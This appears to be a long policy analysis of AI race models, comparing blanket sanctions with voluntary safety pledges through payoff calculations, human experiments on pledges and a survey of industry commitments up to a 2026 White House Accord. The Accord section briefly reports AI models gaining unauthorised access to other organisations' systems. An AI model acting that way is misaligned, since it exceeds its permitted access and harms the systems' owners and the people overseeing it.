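Under rules that bind everyone, any developer can be sanctioned, either by rivals, who slow their own development to do so, or by an institution, which can act without slowing those rivals. Under pledges, rivals and institutions can sanction only developers that signed.

The table shows the share of time that a population plays UNSAFE in the long run, at one level of risk from each zone. The figures are recalculated from the payoffs in the race papers, with s = 1.5, β = 1, a penalty that reduces the offender's speed by 1, and a set-up cost of 0.1 per round for signers.

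| Regime | Low-risk zone (p_r = 0.2) | Dilemma zone (p_r = 0.6) | High-risk zone (p_r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Blanket sanction by peers, price 0.3 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Blanket sanction by peers, price 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Blanket sanction by an institution | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pledges enforced by peers, price 0.3 | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Pledges enforced by peers, price 1 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
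| Pledges enforced by an institution | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Han and colleagues report the same pattern over the whole range of risk. A low-cost blanket sanction makes SAFE common in much of the low-risk zone, a high-cost one leaves UNSAFE common in much of the dilemma zone, and pledges avoid both problems.

In the dilemma zone, however, a blanket sanction works as well as a pledge if it takes few resources to impose. The case for pledges therefore depends on the low-risk zone and on races in which punishing a rival takes a lot of resources.

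### Why blanket sanctions overshoot or fail

At a disaster risk of 0.2, developers who all take risks earn about 62 a round each. A punisher that gives up the smaller amount to punish its rival overtakes it and earns the 71.5 calculated earlier, so risk-takers copy the punisher. Once they have all switched, nobody is left to overtake and everyone earns 51, about a sixth less than when they all took risks.

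The disaster risk has little effect on this result. Even if UNSAFE conduct were harmless, punishers would still be risk-dominant, by 122.5 to 78.7. In a large population, a lone punisher earns less than the risk-takers around it only when the risk is below about 0.07. Below that level, risk-takers earn more from competing with each other than the punisher earns by winning. In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues attribute over-regulation to penalties that leave the punisher moving faster than the developer it punishes.

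A sanction that sets the punisher back a lot fails for a different reason. If punishing stops the punisher altogether, the first punisher in a population of risk-takers has to punish everyone. It loses 1 a round while the others earn 31 at a risk of 0.6, so no one copies it. The first conditional pledger loses nothing, because it also plays UNSAFE against developers that haven't signed, and it can wait for another developer to sign.

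An institution avoids that problem but has to choose the size of the penalty. If the penalty brings a risk-taker's speed below 1, the careful developer wins the race and SAFE prevails at every level of risk. If it leaves the risk-taker even slightly faster, the risk-taker still takes the prize, and SAFE prevails only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3(s − s_β)).

A penalty of 0.5 is very severe in a race where shortcuts raise a developer's speed by 40%. Where shortcuts double the speed, the same penalty lowers the risk above which SAFE prevails only from 0.83 to 0.78, so most of the dilemma zone, which begins at 0.5, remains. Han and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.5 at various speeds and found less over-regulation than with a penalty of 1, but also less safety in the dilemma zone.

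A sanction can lower developers' earnings without changing their conduct. With s = 2 and a risk of 0.2, developers still take risks under the 0.5 penalty, but they earn 62 a round instead of 82 because the penalty slows them all down. The paper's charts plot how often developers play UNSAFE, so they don't show this loss.

Pledges also need a heavy enough penalty. With s = 2, a risk of 0.6 and an institution that cuts a cheat's speed by only 0.5, false pledgers keep spreading, and the population consists of honest signers only about one-seventh of the time. But the designers of a pledge can set the penalty higher than necessary, because as long as nobody is wrongly accused, even a huge penalty does no harm to developers that keep their word or never gave it. A huge blanket sanction, by contrast, causes over-regulation.

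### What a regulator would have to know

The boundary between the low-risk and dilemma zones moves with the speed advantage, so a regulator can't decide whether to act from the disaster risk alone. A disaster risk of 0.4 is in the dilemma zone if shortcuts make a developer 1.5 times as fast, but in the low-risk zone if they make it twice as fast.

Collingridge's problem is that people learn about a technology's risks too late. Han and colleagues point out that auditors may have to examine an AI system, and many people may have to use it, before anyone knows how risky it is. By then, a developer has already won the race to build it.

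None of the papers estimates how much developers lose when the regulator doesn't know the disaster risk, but their payoffs allow a rough figure. Suppose s = 1.5 and every disaster risk from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Developers then earn an average of about 48 a round with no rule, 51 under a blanket sanction strong enough to make everyone play SAFE, and 55 with pledges that work perfectly. A regulator that knows nothing about the risk would therefore do better to sanction every risk-taker than to sanction none. Pledges that work perfectly would add about 9% to earnings under the blanket sanction, but a set-up cost of 7 a round would cancel the gain.

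Rewards are another option when nobody knows the risk. In the paper on incentives, rewarders, which give up speed to help SAFE rivals, never displace risk-taking in the low-risk zone. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice under uncertainty, and strong sanctions suitable where the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products. But rewards improve on the basic game only if the receiver gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 and the receiver gains 3, rewarders are risk-dominant against risk-takers from a risk of 0.44, compared with 0.78 in the basic game. Rewarders also stay rare, because a SAFE developer that accepts help and gives none does better. When developers could both punish and reward, punishers displaced rewarders, so an industry left to itself would probably end up with punishment, which over-regulates.

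Pledges shift the need to know the risk onto the developers, who have to decide whether to sign. The model makes this decision easy by having developers compare average earnings that already include the chance of disaster. At a risk of 0.6, for example, risk-takers average 31 a round, although each one actually either earns 77 or loses everything. A developer that looked at its rivals before any disaster had happened would see risk-takers earning 77 and honest signers earning 51, and would abandon its pledge at any level of risk.

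Collingridge's problem therefore also applies to developers. They may know their own systems better than a regulator does, but they have more to gain from believing the risk is low.

### Harm to people outside the race

Han and colleagues measure social welfare for developers alone. In the paper on incentives, they distinguish AI from climate change on the grounds that AI's risk falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone together, but users have no payoff in the model. *Humans Are More Diverse* keeps the same assumption in its recent version of the race, where a company that plays UNSAFE risks only its own earnings.

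In the variant with shared disasters described earlier, a developer's disaster harms its rival only if the rival plays SAFE, so two risk-takers never suffer from each other's disasters. If either risk-taker's disaster ruined both, each would earn 77p² instead of 77p. Playing SAFE together would then be better than taking risks together once the risk exceeded about 0.19, instead of 0.34, and conditional pledgers would gain the advantage over open risk-takers at the same threshold. Pledges can deal with this kind of harm because the developers that suffer it are the ones that choose whether to sign.

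Harm to outsiders doesn't affect that choice. Suppose that each disaster costs other people as much as the whole prize, B. This assumption and the calculation that follows are not in any of the papers. A race between two risk-takers lasts about 67 rounds, so a disaster costs outsiders 150 a round, and each developer causes one with probability p_r. Counting that harm, universal UNSAFE conduct is better than universal SAFE conduct only when

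77p − 150p_r > 51,

which means a risk below about 0.11. If a disaster costs outsiders a third of the prize, the limit is about 0.20. In general, for a harm of h times the prize, it is roughly (1 − 1/s)/(1 + 2h).

The developers' own earnings are the same as before, so under pledges open risk-taking still spreads up to a risk of about 0.33. When the harm equals the prize, pledges permit risk-taking at risk levels between 0.11 and 0.33, which harms society more than it benefits the developers. The papers call it over-regulation when a blanket sanction prevents this risk-taking.

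This can change which regime looks best. If all levels of risk are again equally likely and a disaster does outsiders harm equal to the whole prize, the average value to society per developer is about 3 a round with no rule, 47 with pledges and 51 with an effective blanket sanction. Pledges do better than the blanket sanction only if the harm to outsiders is less than about half the prize, but they remain far better than no rule. The payoffs also leave out any public benefit from faster progress, which would shift the comparison back towards risk-taking.

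The market may make developers bear some of the harm. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on an AI model bear safety-related costs, so the provider can charge them more for a safer model, and competition among these companies generally raises investment in safety. This incentive covers harm to customers but not to people who never bought anything. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists as an open question which institutions would best align firms' competitive goals with the safety concerns of users and society.

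The review also mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to share extraordinary profits widely. In the race this would compensate the public but make developers hardly any more careful, because the size of the prize almost cancels out of the conditions that separate the zones. If the winner gave away nine-tenths of the prize, SAFE would prevail without help once the risk reached 0.755, instead of 0.775.

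### Voluntary to join, enforced afterwards

Han and colleagues describe their pledge scheme, which includes enforcement, as closer to regulation backed by law than to soft law, and at one point call it a voluntary "hard law" mechanism. They expect the institution behind it to be international, since the developers may be anywhere in the world. They also say it wouldn't need the extensive legal arrangements of the Windfall Clause, because ordinary contracts could bind the signers.

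These two expectations are hard to combine. A contract between companies in different countries works only if both will obey the same court, and setting up an international body is a large legal undertaking. Like a general rule, an enforced pledge needs a standard of safe conduct, someone to check compliance and penalties strong enough to deter violations. But it doesn't require authority over developers that refuse to sign, or a decision in advance about which races are dangerous enough to regulate.

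The paper's comparison with vaccines suggests that, instead of imposing a speed penalty, a regulator could withhold the prize from any developer that ignored the precautions. A vaccine developer can't collect its prize until the authorities have approved the product, while the winner of an AI race can release its product without approval. Under this rule, a risk-taker would earn at most 2.4 a round from its intermediate products, compared with 51 for careful developers racing each other. The rule would over-regulate the low-risk zone as much as a strong blanket sanction would. But it would not depend on catching the risk-taker early in the race, as a speed penalty does, and it would also bind developers that had refused to sign a pledge.

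### The enforcer's budget

An institution has to pay for what it does, and the pledge model leaves this out. Work on simpler cooperation games gives some idea of the amounts. Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, calculated the smallest reward per cooperator, or fine per defector, that keeps cooperation at a chosen level. With N players, cooperation worth v at a cost of k, and a target share ω, it is

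θ = k + v/(N − 1) + ln(ω/(1 − ω))/((N − 1)β).

With v = 2, k = 1, 100 players and β = 0.1, reaching 90% cooperation requires about 1.24 per person, a little more than the cost of cooperating.

The institution's total spending rises faster than the square of the population. When players respond only weakly to payoffs, it spends about N²θH from a newcomer's arrival until the population is uniform again, where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). At the same θ, that is about 180 times as much for a hundred players as for ten, which is encouraging for a field with only a few leading companies. The spending also recurs, because new defectors keep appearing. When players respond strongly enough to payoffs, a bigger incentive can cost less in total, probably because the population settles sooner.

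Combining rewards and fines yields the same level of cooperation for even less money. In *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (2023), Duong, Durbac and Han model an institution that rewards cooperators while they are few and fines defectors once defectors are few. If ten players in a hundred cooperate, the institution gives ten rewards instead of ninety fines of the same size. The method assumes that the institution knows how many players are cooperating, which a regulator of AI developers would find hard to establish. A list of signatories would help, but it wouldn't identify the false pledgers.

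*Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) models an institution that divides a budget of u per player between rewarding players who sign a pledge and enforcing it, either by rewarding signers who cooperate or by fining signers who don't. Honest signers are risk-dominant against cheats when the amount spent on enforcement exceeds k, whether it goes on rewards or fines. The rest can go to rewards for signing, which allow the agreement to work with a higher set-up cost.

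With v = 2, k = 1 and u = 1.5, the institution must spend just over 1 on conduct, which leaves almost 0.5 for signing. This split raises the highest workable set-up cost from 2 to nearly 4 under fines, and from 5 to nearly 6 under rewards. Rewards do better because a payment for honest conduct is also a reason to sign, and Han concludes that they promote cooperation better than fines if the budget is large enough. In a later paper on technology choice, *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, rewards also produced more coordination than fines at every budget.

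The comparison makes rewards look somewhat better than they are. Once everyone complies, an institution that relies on rewards must keep paying the full 1.5 per head, while one that relies on fines has nobody left to fine and pays only for signing. Subsidies for AI companies would also need public money. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, audits and fines need no extra funds, but they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI.

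None of these budgets includes the cost of finding out what a developer has done. Somebody would have to keep judging whether companies' safety tests were thorough, even if every company behaved perfectly. A blanket rule requires this for every developer, while a pledge requires it only for those that signed. In Han's model, the signers share the set-up cost as a fee that maintains the institution. If AI developers paid their inspectors this way, the fee would count towards the limits on the set-up cost worked out earlier. At a disaster risk of 0.6, each signer could afford up to about 20 a round, but at 0.35 each could afford less than 1, which is less than the safety precautions cost.

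## Experiments on pledges with people and language models

The developers in these models copy whoever earns more. People also care about fairness, and some keep promises that cost them money, so economists and psychologists have tested pledge systems with real players, covering only one or two parts of the system in each experiment. Most of these experiments use the public goods game, as the models of refusal do.

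### Promises without penalties

In the race model, a pledge without a penalty fails once false pledgers appear. Such pledges work somewhat better among people. According to Levati (2009), one of the most consistent findings on social dilemmas is that talk increases cooperation, even when it costs nothing, binds nobody and can't be verified. Players don't have to know who the others are or discuss the problem, so the exchange of promises is the likely cause.

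Chen and Komorita (1994), in *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma*, had players pledge a fraction of their money before they contributed. Kurzban et al. (2001) count this study among the evidence that people want to give about as much as the rest of their group, without exploiting the others or being exploited. On that view, a pledge helps because players then know what to expect from each other. The conditional pledger in the race model behaves similarly, but only because doing so earns more.

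Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested unenforced promises in a harder game modeled on the Paris climate agreement, under which countries set their own targets and review each other's progress. In Magdeburg, 195 students played in groups of five. Each had 20 poker chips, 5 worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a catastrophe cost each member €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points.

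Above 50 chips, each €1 chip contributed is worth €0.45 to its owner and €2.25 to the group. Before contributing, each group chose a nonbinding target and each player announced a nonbinding pledge. In three of the four versions, the players also graded each other, either after the pledges, halfway through the contributions or at the end.

In every version, groups pledged less than the target and contributed less than they pledged. Without grades, groups contributed about 58 chips on average, which left an 84% chance of catastrophe. With grades at the end, they contributed about 69, which left a 62% chance, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.112). Grades mostly raised pledges, and grades given earlier had no significant effect on contributions.

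Players who promised little nearly always gave little, while those who promised a lot gave a lot only some of the time. The six worst groups pledged about 75 chips on average and contributed 50 or fewer. In the first of the two contribution stages, these groups averaged 1.7 members who gave five chips or fewer, compared with 0.1 in the eleven best groups. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that the other members cut their contributions once they saw this. False pledgers thus did the damage the model predicts, although a few groups nearly reached full cooperation without any penalty.

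Each extra chip a player expected from the others was associated with 0.77 more chips contributed by that player, compared with only 0.31 for each extra chip pledged. Players also graded themselves more leniently than the others did. At the end, they gave themselves an average of 2.4 and received 3.6 from the others, on a scale where 1 is best.

Making promises binding doesn't always increase cooperation. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers could make public statements before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation fell when they could publicly commit to an action. In *The voluntary provision of a public good with binding multi-round commitments* (2006), players in groups of four could commit to a binding minimum contribution to the common project for the next five rounds, but average contributions did not rise.

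This may be because such a commitment binds only the player who makes it, and the others can respond by giving less. In the race model, by contrast, a signature has no effect unless the other developer signs too. The evidence is mixed, though. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues cite several experiments in which prior commitments increased cooperation, both in single encounters and longer relationships.

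### Refusing to join

Barrett's argument about treaties implies that an agreement will attract only the smallest number of members for whom it is worthwhile. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested this prediction with 164 people in Amsterdam, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Players received 20 points a round, and each point they contributed gave every group member 0.4 points.

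In the version with agreements, players first said whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute all their points. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and voted on whether to form the agreement. A single vote against blocked it. If the agreement formed, its members shared a set-up cost of 2 points, and the computer contributed all their points for them. Players outside the agreement could contribute any amount.

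If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20 points. If three players form an agreement, each of them earns 23.3 points and the outsider earns 44. If all four join, each earns 31.5. The fourth player therefore does best to stay out if the other three go ahead, and players who care only about points should accept this outcome. In a second version, each point contributed gave every member 0.65 points, so an agreement was worthwhile with only two players.

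The table shows how often an agreement went ahead, depending on how many players were willing to join.

| Players willing to join | Each point pays 0.4 | Each point pays 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 28% |
| Two | 3% | 38% |
| Three | 23% | 37% |
| All four | 69% | 91% |

Three players usually chose not to go ahead without the fourth, even when each could have gained 3.3 points by doing so. Of the agreements that formed, 83% included everybody in the first version and 68% in the second. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. By their formula, a player in the first version votes against a three-person agreement if each point of the outsider's lead feels like losing at least about a sixth of a point. In the second version the agreement is worth much more, so the resentment would have to be about five times as strong for the player to vote against it, which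 fits the higher rates in the right-hand column.

Voting no may also have been a tactic. The same four people met again in the next round, so refusing to go ahead without the fourth member put pressure on that member to join. Whatever their motive, players carried out the threat to cancel, which treaty theory had suggested they would not do.

In the first version, the option to form agreements raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points. In the second version, the increase was small and not significant. When players in the second version tried and failed to reach an agreement, they contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.07). Failing to reach an agreement may therefore leave a group worse off than never negotiating.

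Members in these two versions could not cheat. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) let members cheat and replaced the enforcing institution with a deposit. Players who joined paid the deposit before deciding how much to contribute, and got it back if they kept the agreement. Members who cheated lost it, even if they had no money left by then. If too few players joined, the agreement lapsed and those who had joined got their deposits back immediately.

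The deposits achieved nearly full efficiency when the agreement required everyone to join, but were far less effective and sometimes disruptive when it required only some players to join. A working paper, McEvoy (2008), reports similar results. Letting members break their commitments while making them pay for enforcement lowered total contributions, partly because many members cheated. Requiring everyone to join raised contributions significantly.

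*When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* separates refusing to join from joining and then not complying, by letting players do either. Enforcement of compliance significantly improved compliance only when participation was also enforced. These experiments support the evolutionary models' finding that penalties on signers can't make up for refusals. They also suggest that the best response to a refuser is to go ahead only if everyone joins, at least in groups of about four. In the models, that rule lets a single refusal cancel too many good projects when groups are larger.

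### Penalties that should be too weak

In the models, a penalty has little effect until it is large enough to make cheating unprofitable, but people respond to much smaller penalties. Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, had 144 students in Brescia play in groups of six that changed every round. Each player could pay 10 units to give the other five a total of 20 units. After ten ordinary rounds, some players faced a fine of 5 for not helping and others received a reward of 5 for helping, so players still earned more by not helping. Some could also sit out a round and earn nothing.

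The table gives the share of choices to help over the ten rounds that followed.

| | No incentive | Fine of 5 | Reward of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must play | 15% | 55% | 32% |
| Players may sit out | 21% | 45% | 49% |

A fine worth half the cost of helping more than tripled the share of players who helped. Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that the fine marked not helping as wrong. Cooperation still declined over the ten rounds, as it did under every set of rules.

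The fine worked slightly less well when players could sit out, although the difference was only weakly significant. Players sat out in 15% of cases, and those who had helped least in the earlier rounds did so most often. The pledge model predicts this response to penalties. With rewards, the option to sit out helped. Bravo and Squazzoni had expected fines to work better because of evolutionary models by Sasaki and others. They think combining voluntary entry with a reward made players expect more cooperation from one another.

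Without incentives, the option to sit out made no significant difference. But Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, found that voluntary participation had a positive effect in a game played only once. In both experiments, however, players who left gave up the benefits of the project, while a developer can refuse a safety pledge and still benefit from it.

*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) found that deposits too small to deter cheating still increased contributions, even when players were unsure how much the project would benefit them. Cherry and McEvoy attribute this to coordination, since paying a deposit signals that a member means to take part, which makes it safer for the others to contribute.

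Agreeing to a penalty may itself make people comply. The working-paper version of Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) describes an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which mild penalties imposed from outside didn't produce compliance, but compliance improved substantially when participants voted for the penalties themselves. This result supports pledges over blanket sanctions. The race papers don't make this argument, since a developer in the model responds only to the size of a penalty.

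In the race model, only the wronged partner or an institution can punish a breach. In *Paying to Punish on a free ride* (McEvoy, 2025), members of an agreement and outsiders could all pay to punish one another, and outsiders who contributed nothing were as likely as members to punish a member who cheated. Companies that refuse a pledge might likewise be quick to publicise a rival's breach of it, though perhaps only to slow the rival down.

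### From students to companies

None of these experiments includes a race. In the Amsterdam experiment, the outsider earned about twice as much as the three members of an agreement. In the earlier illustration with three developers, the refuser earned 60.7 a round and the two that stayed SAFE earned 0.1. A small fine or a sense of fairness may outweigh the temptation to stay out in the first case but have no effect in the second.

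The 2026 paper *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a race, and its main result was that falling behind led to unsafe development. Pledges are meant to relieve that pressure, but none of the strategies in the paper's evolutionary model includes a pledge. A full test of pledges in a race would need a prize for finishing first, a stage for signing pledges, and penalties that apply only to signers.

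Language-model agents could play such a game thousands of times at little cost, but it is unclear how well they would substitute for people. A model's training text probably includes many published studies of the public goods game, so its choices might reproduce their results instead of testing them. Agents would be better subjects for studying whether AI systems that negotiate on a company's behalf keep the agreements they make. The pledge experiments described here can't show this because they had only human players.

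Human players are an imperfect substitute for companies too. The Amsterdam participants earned €23.90 on average for two hours, so voting down an unequal agreement cost them perhaps 20 cents. A board that turned down a profitable agreement because a rival would benefit more would have to justify the decision to its shareholders. The refusals in Amsterdam are therefore weak evidence that fairness would lead AI companies to insist on everyone signing, though in the race model self-interest alone would lead them to do so.

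Laboratory experiments also make it much easier to check whether people keep their pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg's players saw exactly what everyone had promised and given, whereas countries state their climate pledges in terms that are hard to compare. Safety pledges are probably even harder to compare, because a thorough test and a superficial one can have the same name. If five students who can see everything only partly keep their promises, companies that can't will probably break theirs more. Successful pledges in the laboratory are harder to generalize to companies, because they may depend on small stakes and full information.

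Barrett and Dannenberg claim only that an experiment can show whether groups behave differently with a review process than without one. The other experiments also seem best used for comparisons of this kind. The order of the results is more trustworthy than the percentages. The experimental groups of four to six players are closer in size to the small group of leading AI developers than the models' populations of a hundred are.

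Timing is another reason for caution. In the first Amsterdam version, contributions rose to 15.3 points by round 18 and then fell to 11 in the last round, when players no longer had a future with the group. A developer in an AI race would likewise be most tempted to break a pledge when it believed the finish was near.

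## What companies have pledged and what a breach costs them

Since 2023, leading AI companies have signed four widely publicised sets of safety commitments: two at the White House, one at a summit in Seoul and one under European Union law. Three US states have also passed laws that hold large developers to safety policies they write themselves. The table compares these arrangements by the elements of the pledge models. The last row covers the federal consumer law that can apply when a company breaks a public promise.

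| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they promise | Who checks | Penalty for a breach | Companies outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, then fifteen | Testing before release, security, labels on AI content, sharing of risk information | Nobody | None | No consequence |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies | To publish how they measure risks, and to stop if they can't reduce extreme ones | Nobody | None | No consequence |
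| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | About two dozen companies at the start | To meet the AI Act's duties in the ways the Code describes | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same duties and fines |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits | An auditor the company picks, and its own board | None | No consequence |
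| California SB 53, from January 2026 | All large developers | To follow their own published safety framework | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | Large developers can't opt out |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | All large developers | To follow their own published safety framework | A new state office and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Large developers can't opt out |
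| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | All large developers | To follow their own published safety framework | A yearly independent auditor (from 2028) and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Large developers can't opt out |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Any company that makes claims to consumers | Whatever the company chooses to claim | Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order first, and fines for breaking the order | No promise, so nothing to break |

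In the race model, pledges work mostly because signers threaten to play UNSAFE against anyone who refuses to sign. None of the joint frameworks contains this threat. No company's signature depends on a rival's, and no framework needs a minimum number of signatories to take effect. A company that refuses to sign can therefore race against signers that have promised to be careful whatever it does, unless something outside the pledge restrains it.

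### Commitments without a penalty

President Biden's administration announced the earliest commitments in July 2023, signed by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, the promises were non-binding and covered only models more capable than those already available. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined in September. Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) reports that all fifteen promised to test models internally and externally before release, guard against cyberattacks and insider threats, identify AI-generated content with watermarks or similar labels, and share information about risks.

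Breaches of pledges like these are hard to detect. A company could run a superficial test before a release and still keep its promise to test, and the commitments contained no rule about what to do if a test went badly. Signing in 2023 probably required very little of a company, and one that signed without meaning to comply faced no penalty, so the fifteen signatures are weak evidence of how many companies meant to slow down for safety.

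The administration could use the prospect of regulation to pressure the signatories. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as an interim step while the administration worked on rules. In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

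The commitments that sixteen companies made in May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, came closer to a promise to play SAFE. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that the companies agreed to publish outlines of how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce its risks sufficiently. A promise to stop is more definite than a promise to test, but each company sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk and decides for itself whether a model has crossed it.

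The Seoul commitments also had the widest reach. Their sixteen signatories included Zhipu AI from China and companies from the United Arab Emirates, but not the Chinese developer DeepSeek. No large Chinese developer has signed either White House document. Chinese participation matters for the problem of refusal because American companies often name Chinese competitors as the reason they can't slow down.

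### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and power tools such as chatbots. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for these companies to show that they meet those duties. It has one chapter each on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is one of them. Companies that sign this chapter promise to write a safety framework, assess severe risks before release and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

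Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta, which refused to sign, has the same legal duties as the signatories but must find its own way to prove that it meets them, which may bring it more requests for information. Signatories get a simpler procedure, and the Commission must consider their commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. In the pledge model, no penalty applies to an open risk-taker, but a real company of this kind can escape the Act only by staying out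 of the European market.

For the first year, the duties carried no penalty. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and it said that until then it would treat signatories that hadn't fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

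The Commission enforces the Act rather than the Code, so breaking a promise in the Code is not automatically an offence. A signatory that ignored one of the Code's measures could argue that it had met the underlying duty another way. But it would have to make that argument to the Commission, which can demand documents and test the model. None of the other joint frameworks has an institution with those powers.

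### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, did not sign the accord.

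The Accord describes four layers of control, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the company intends) during training and deployment. This monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

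The accord mentions hacking because of recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test the controls, or what a board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem. The companies don't have to publish the audit results.

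The Accord's lack of a definition of safe conduct may matter more than its lack of a penalty. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies can "define what counts as safety" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). In the pledge models, both signers promise the same thing, so either can tell when the other has cheated. Under the Accord, the six companies could each have a different standard, and those with lower standards could pass their audits more easily. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, although such meetings carry the antitrust risks discussed earlier.

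Two months later the companies accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes a meeting on 3 December between members of the administration's AI task force and all six companies, so no signatory had dropped out by then. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce the internal controls. CNA names no auditors. Minimum standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date.

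Deadlines make some breaches visible for the first time. In January anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will have trouble explaining why. Outsiders will still find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, wants the auditors to report to an independent federal agency instead of the companies' chief executives, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

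States may supply some of the missing rules. At about the time of the Accord, California passed legislation that creates a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and independent evaluation. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, has called consensus on it "elusive".

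In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to set up a separate voluntary scheme that lets the government examine advanced models before their public release. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government gets up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14. This dispute is consistent with the race game, because a developer that takes part could lose up to a month to a rival that doesn't.

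### State laws that hold a company to its own policy

Three states let their Attorneys General penalise a large developer that breaks its published safety policy, although a policy that a company publishes on its own is not a commitment in the evolutionary models' sense. California's SB 53 was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

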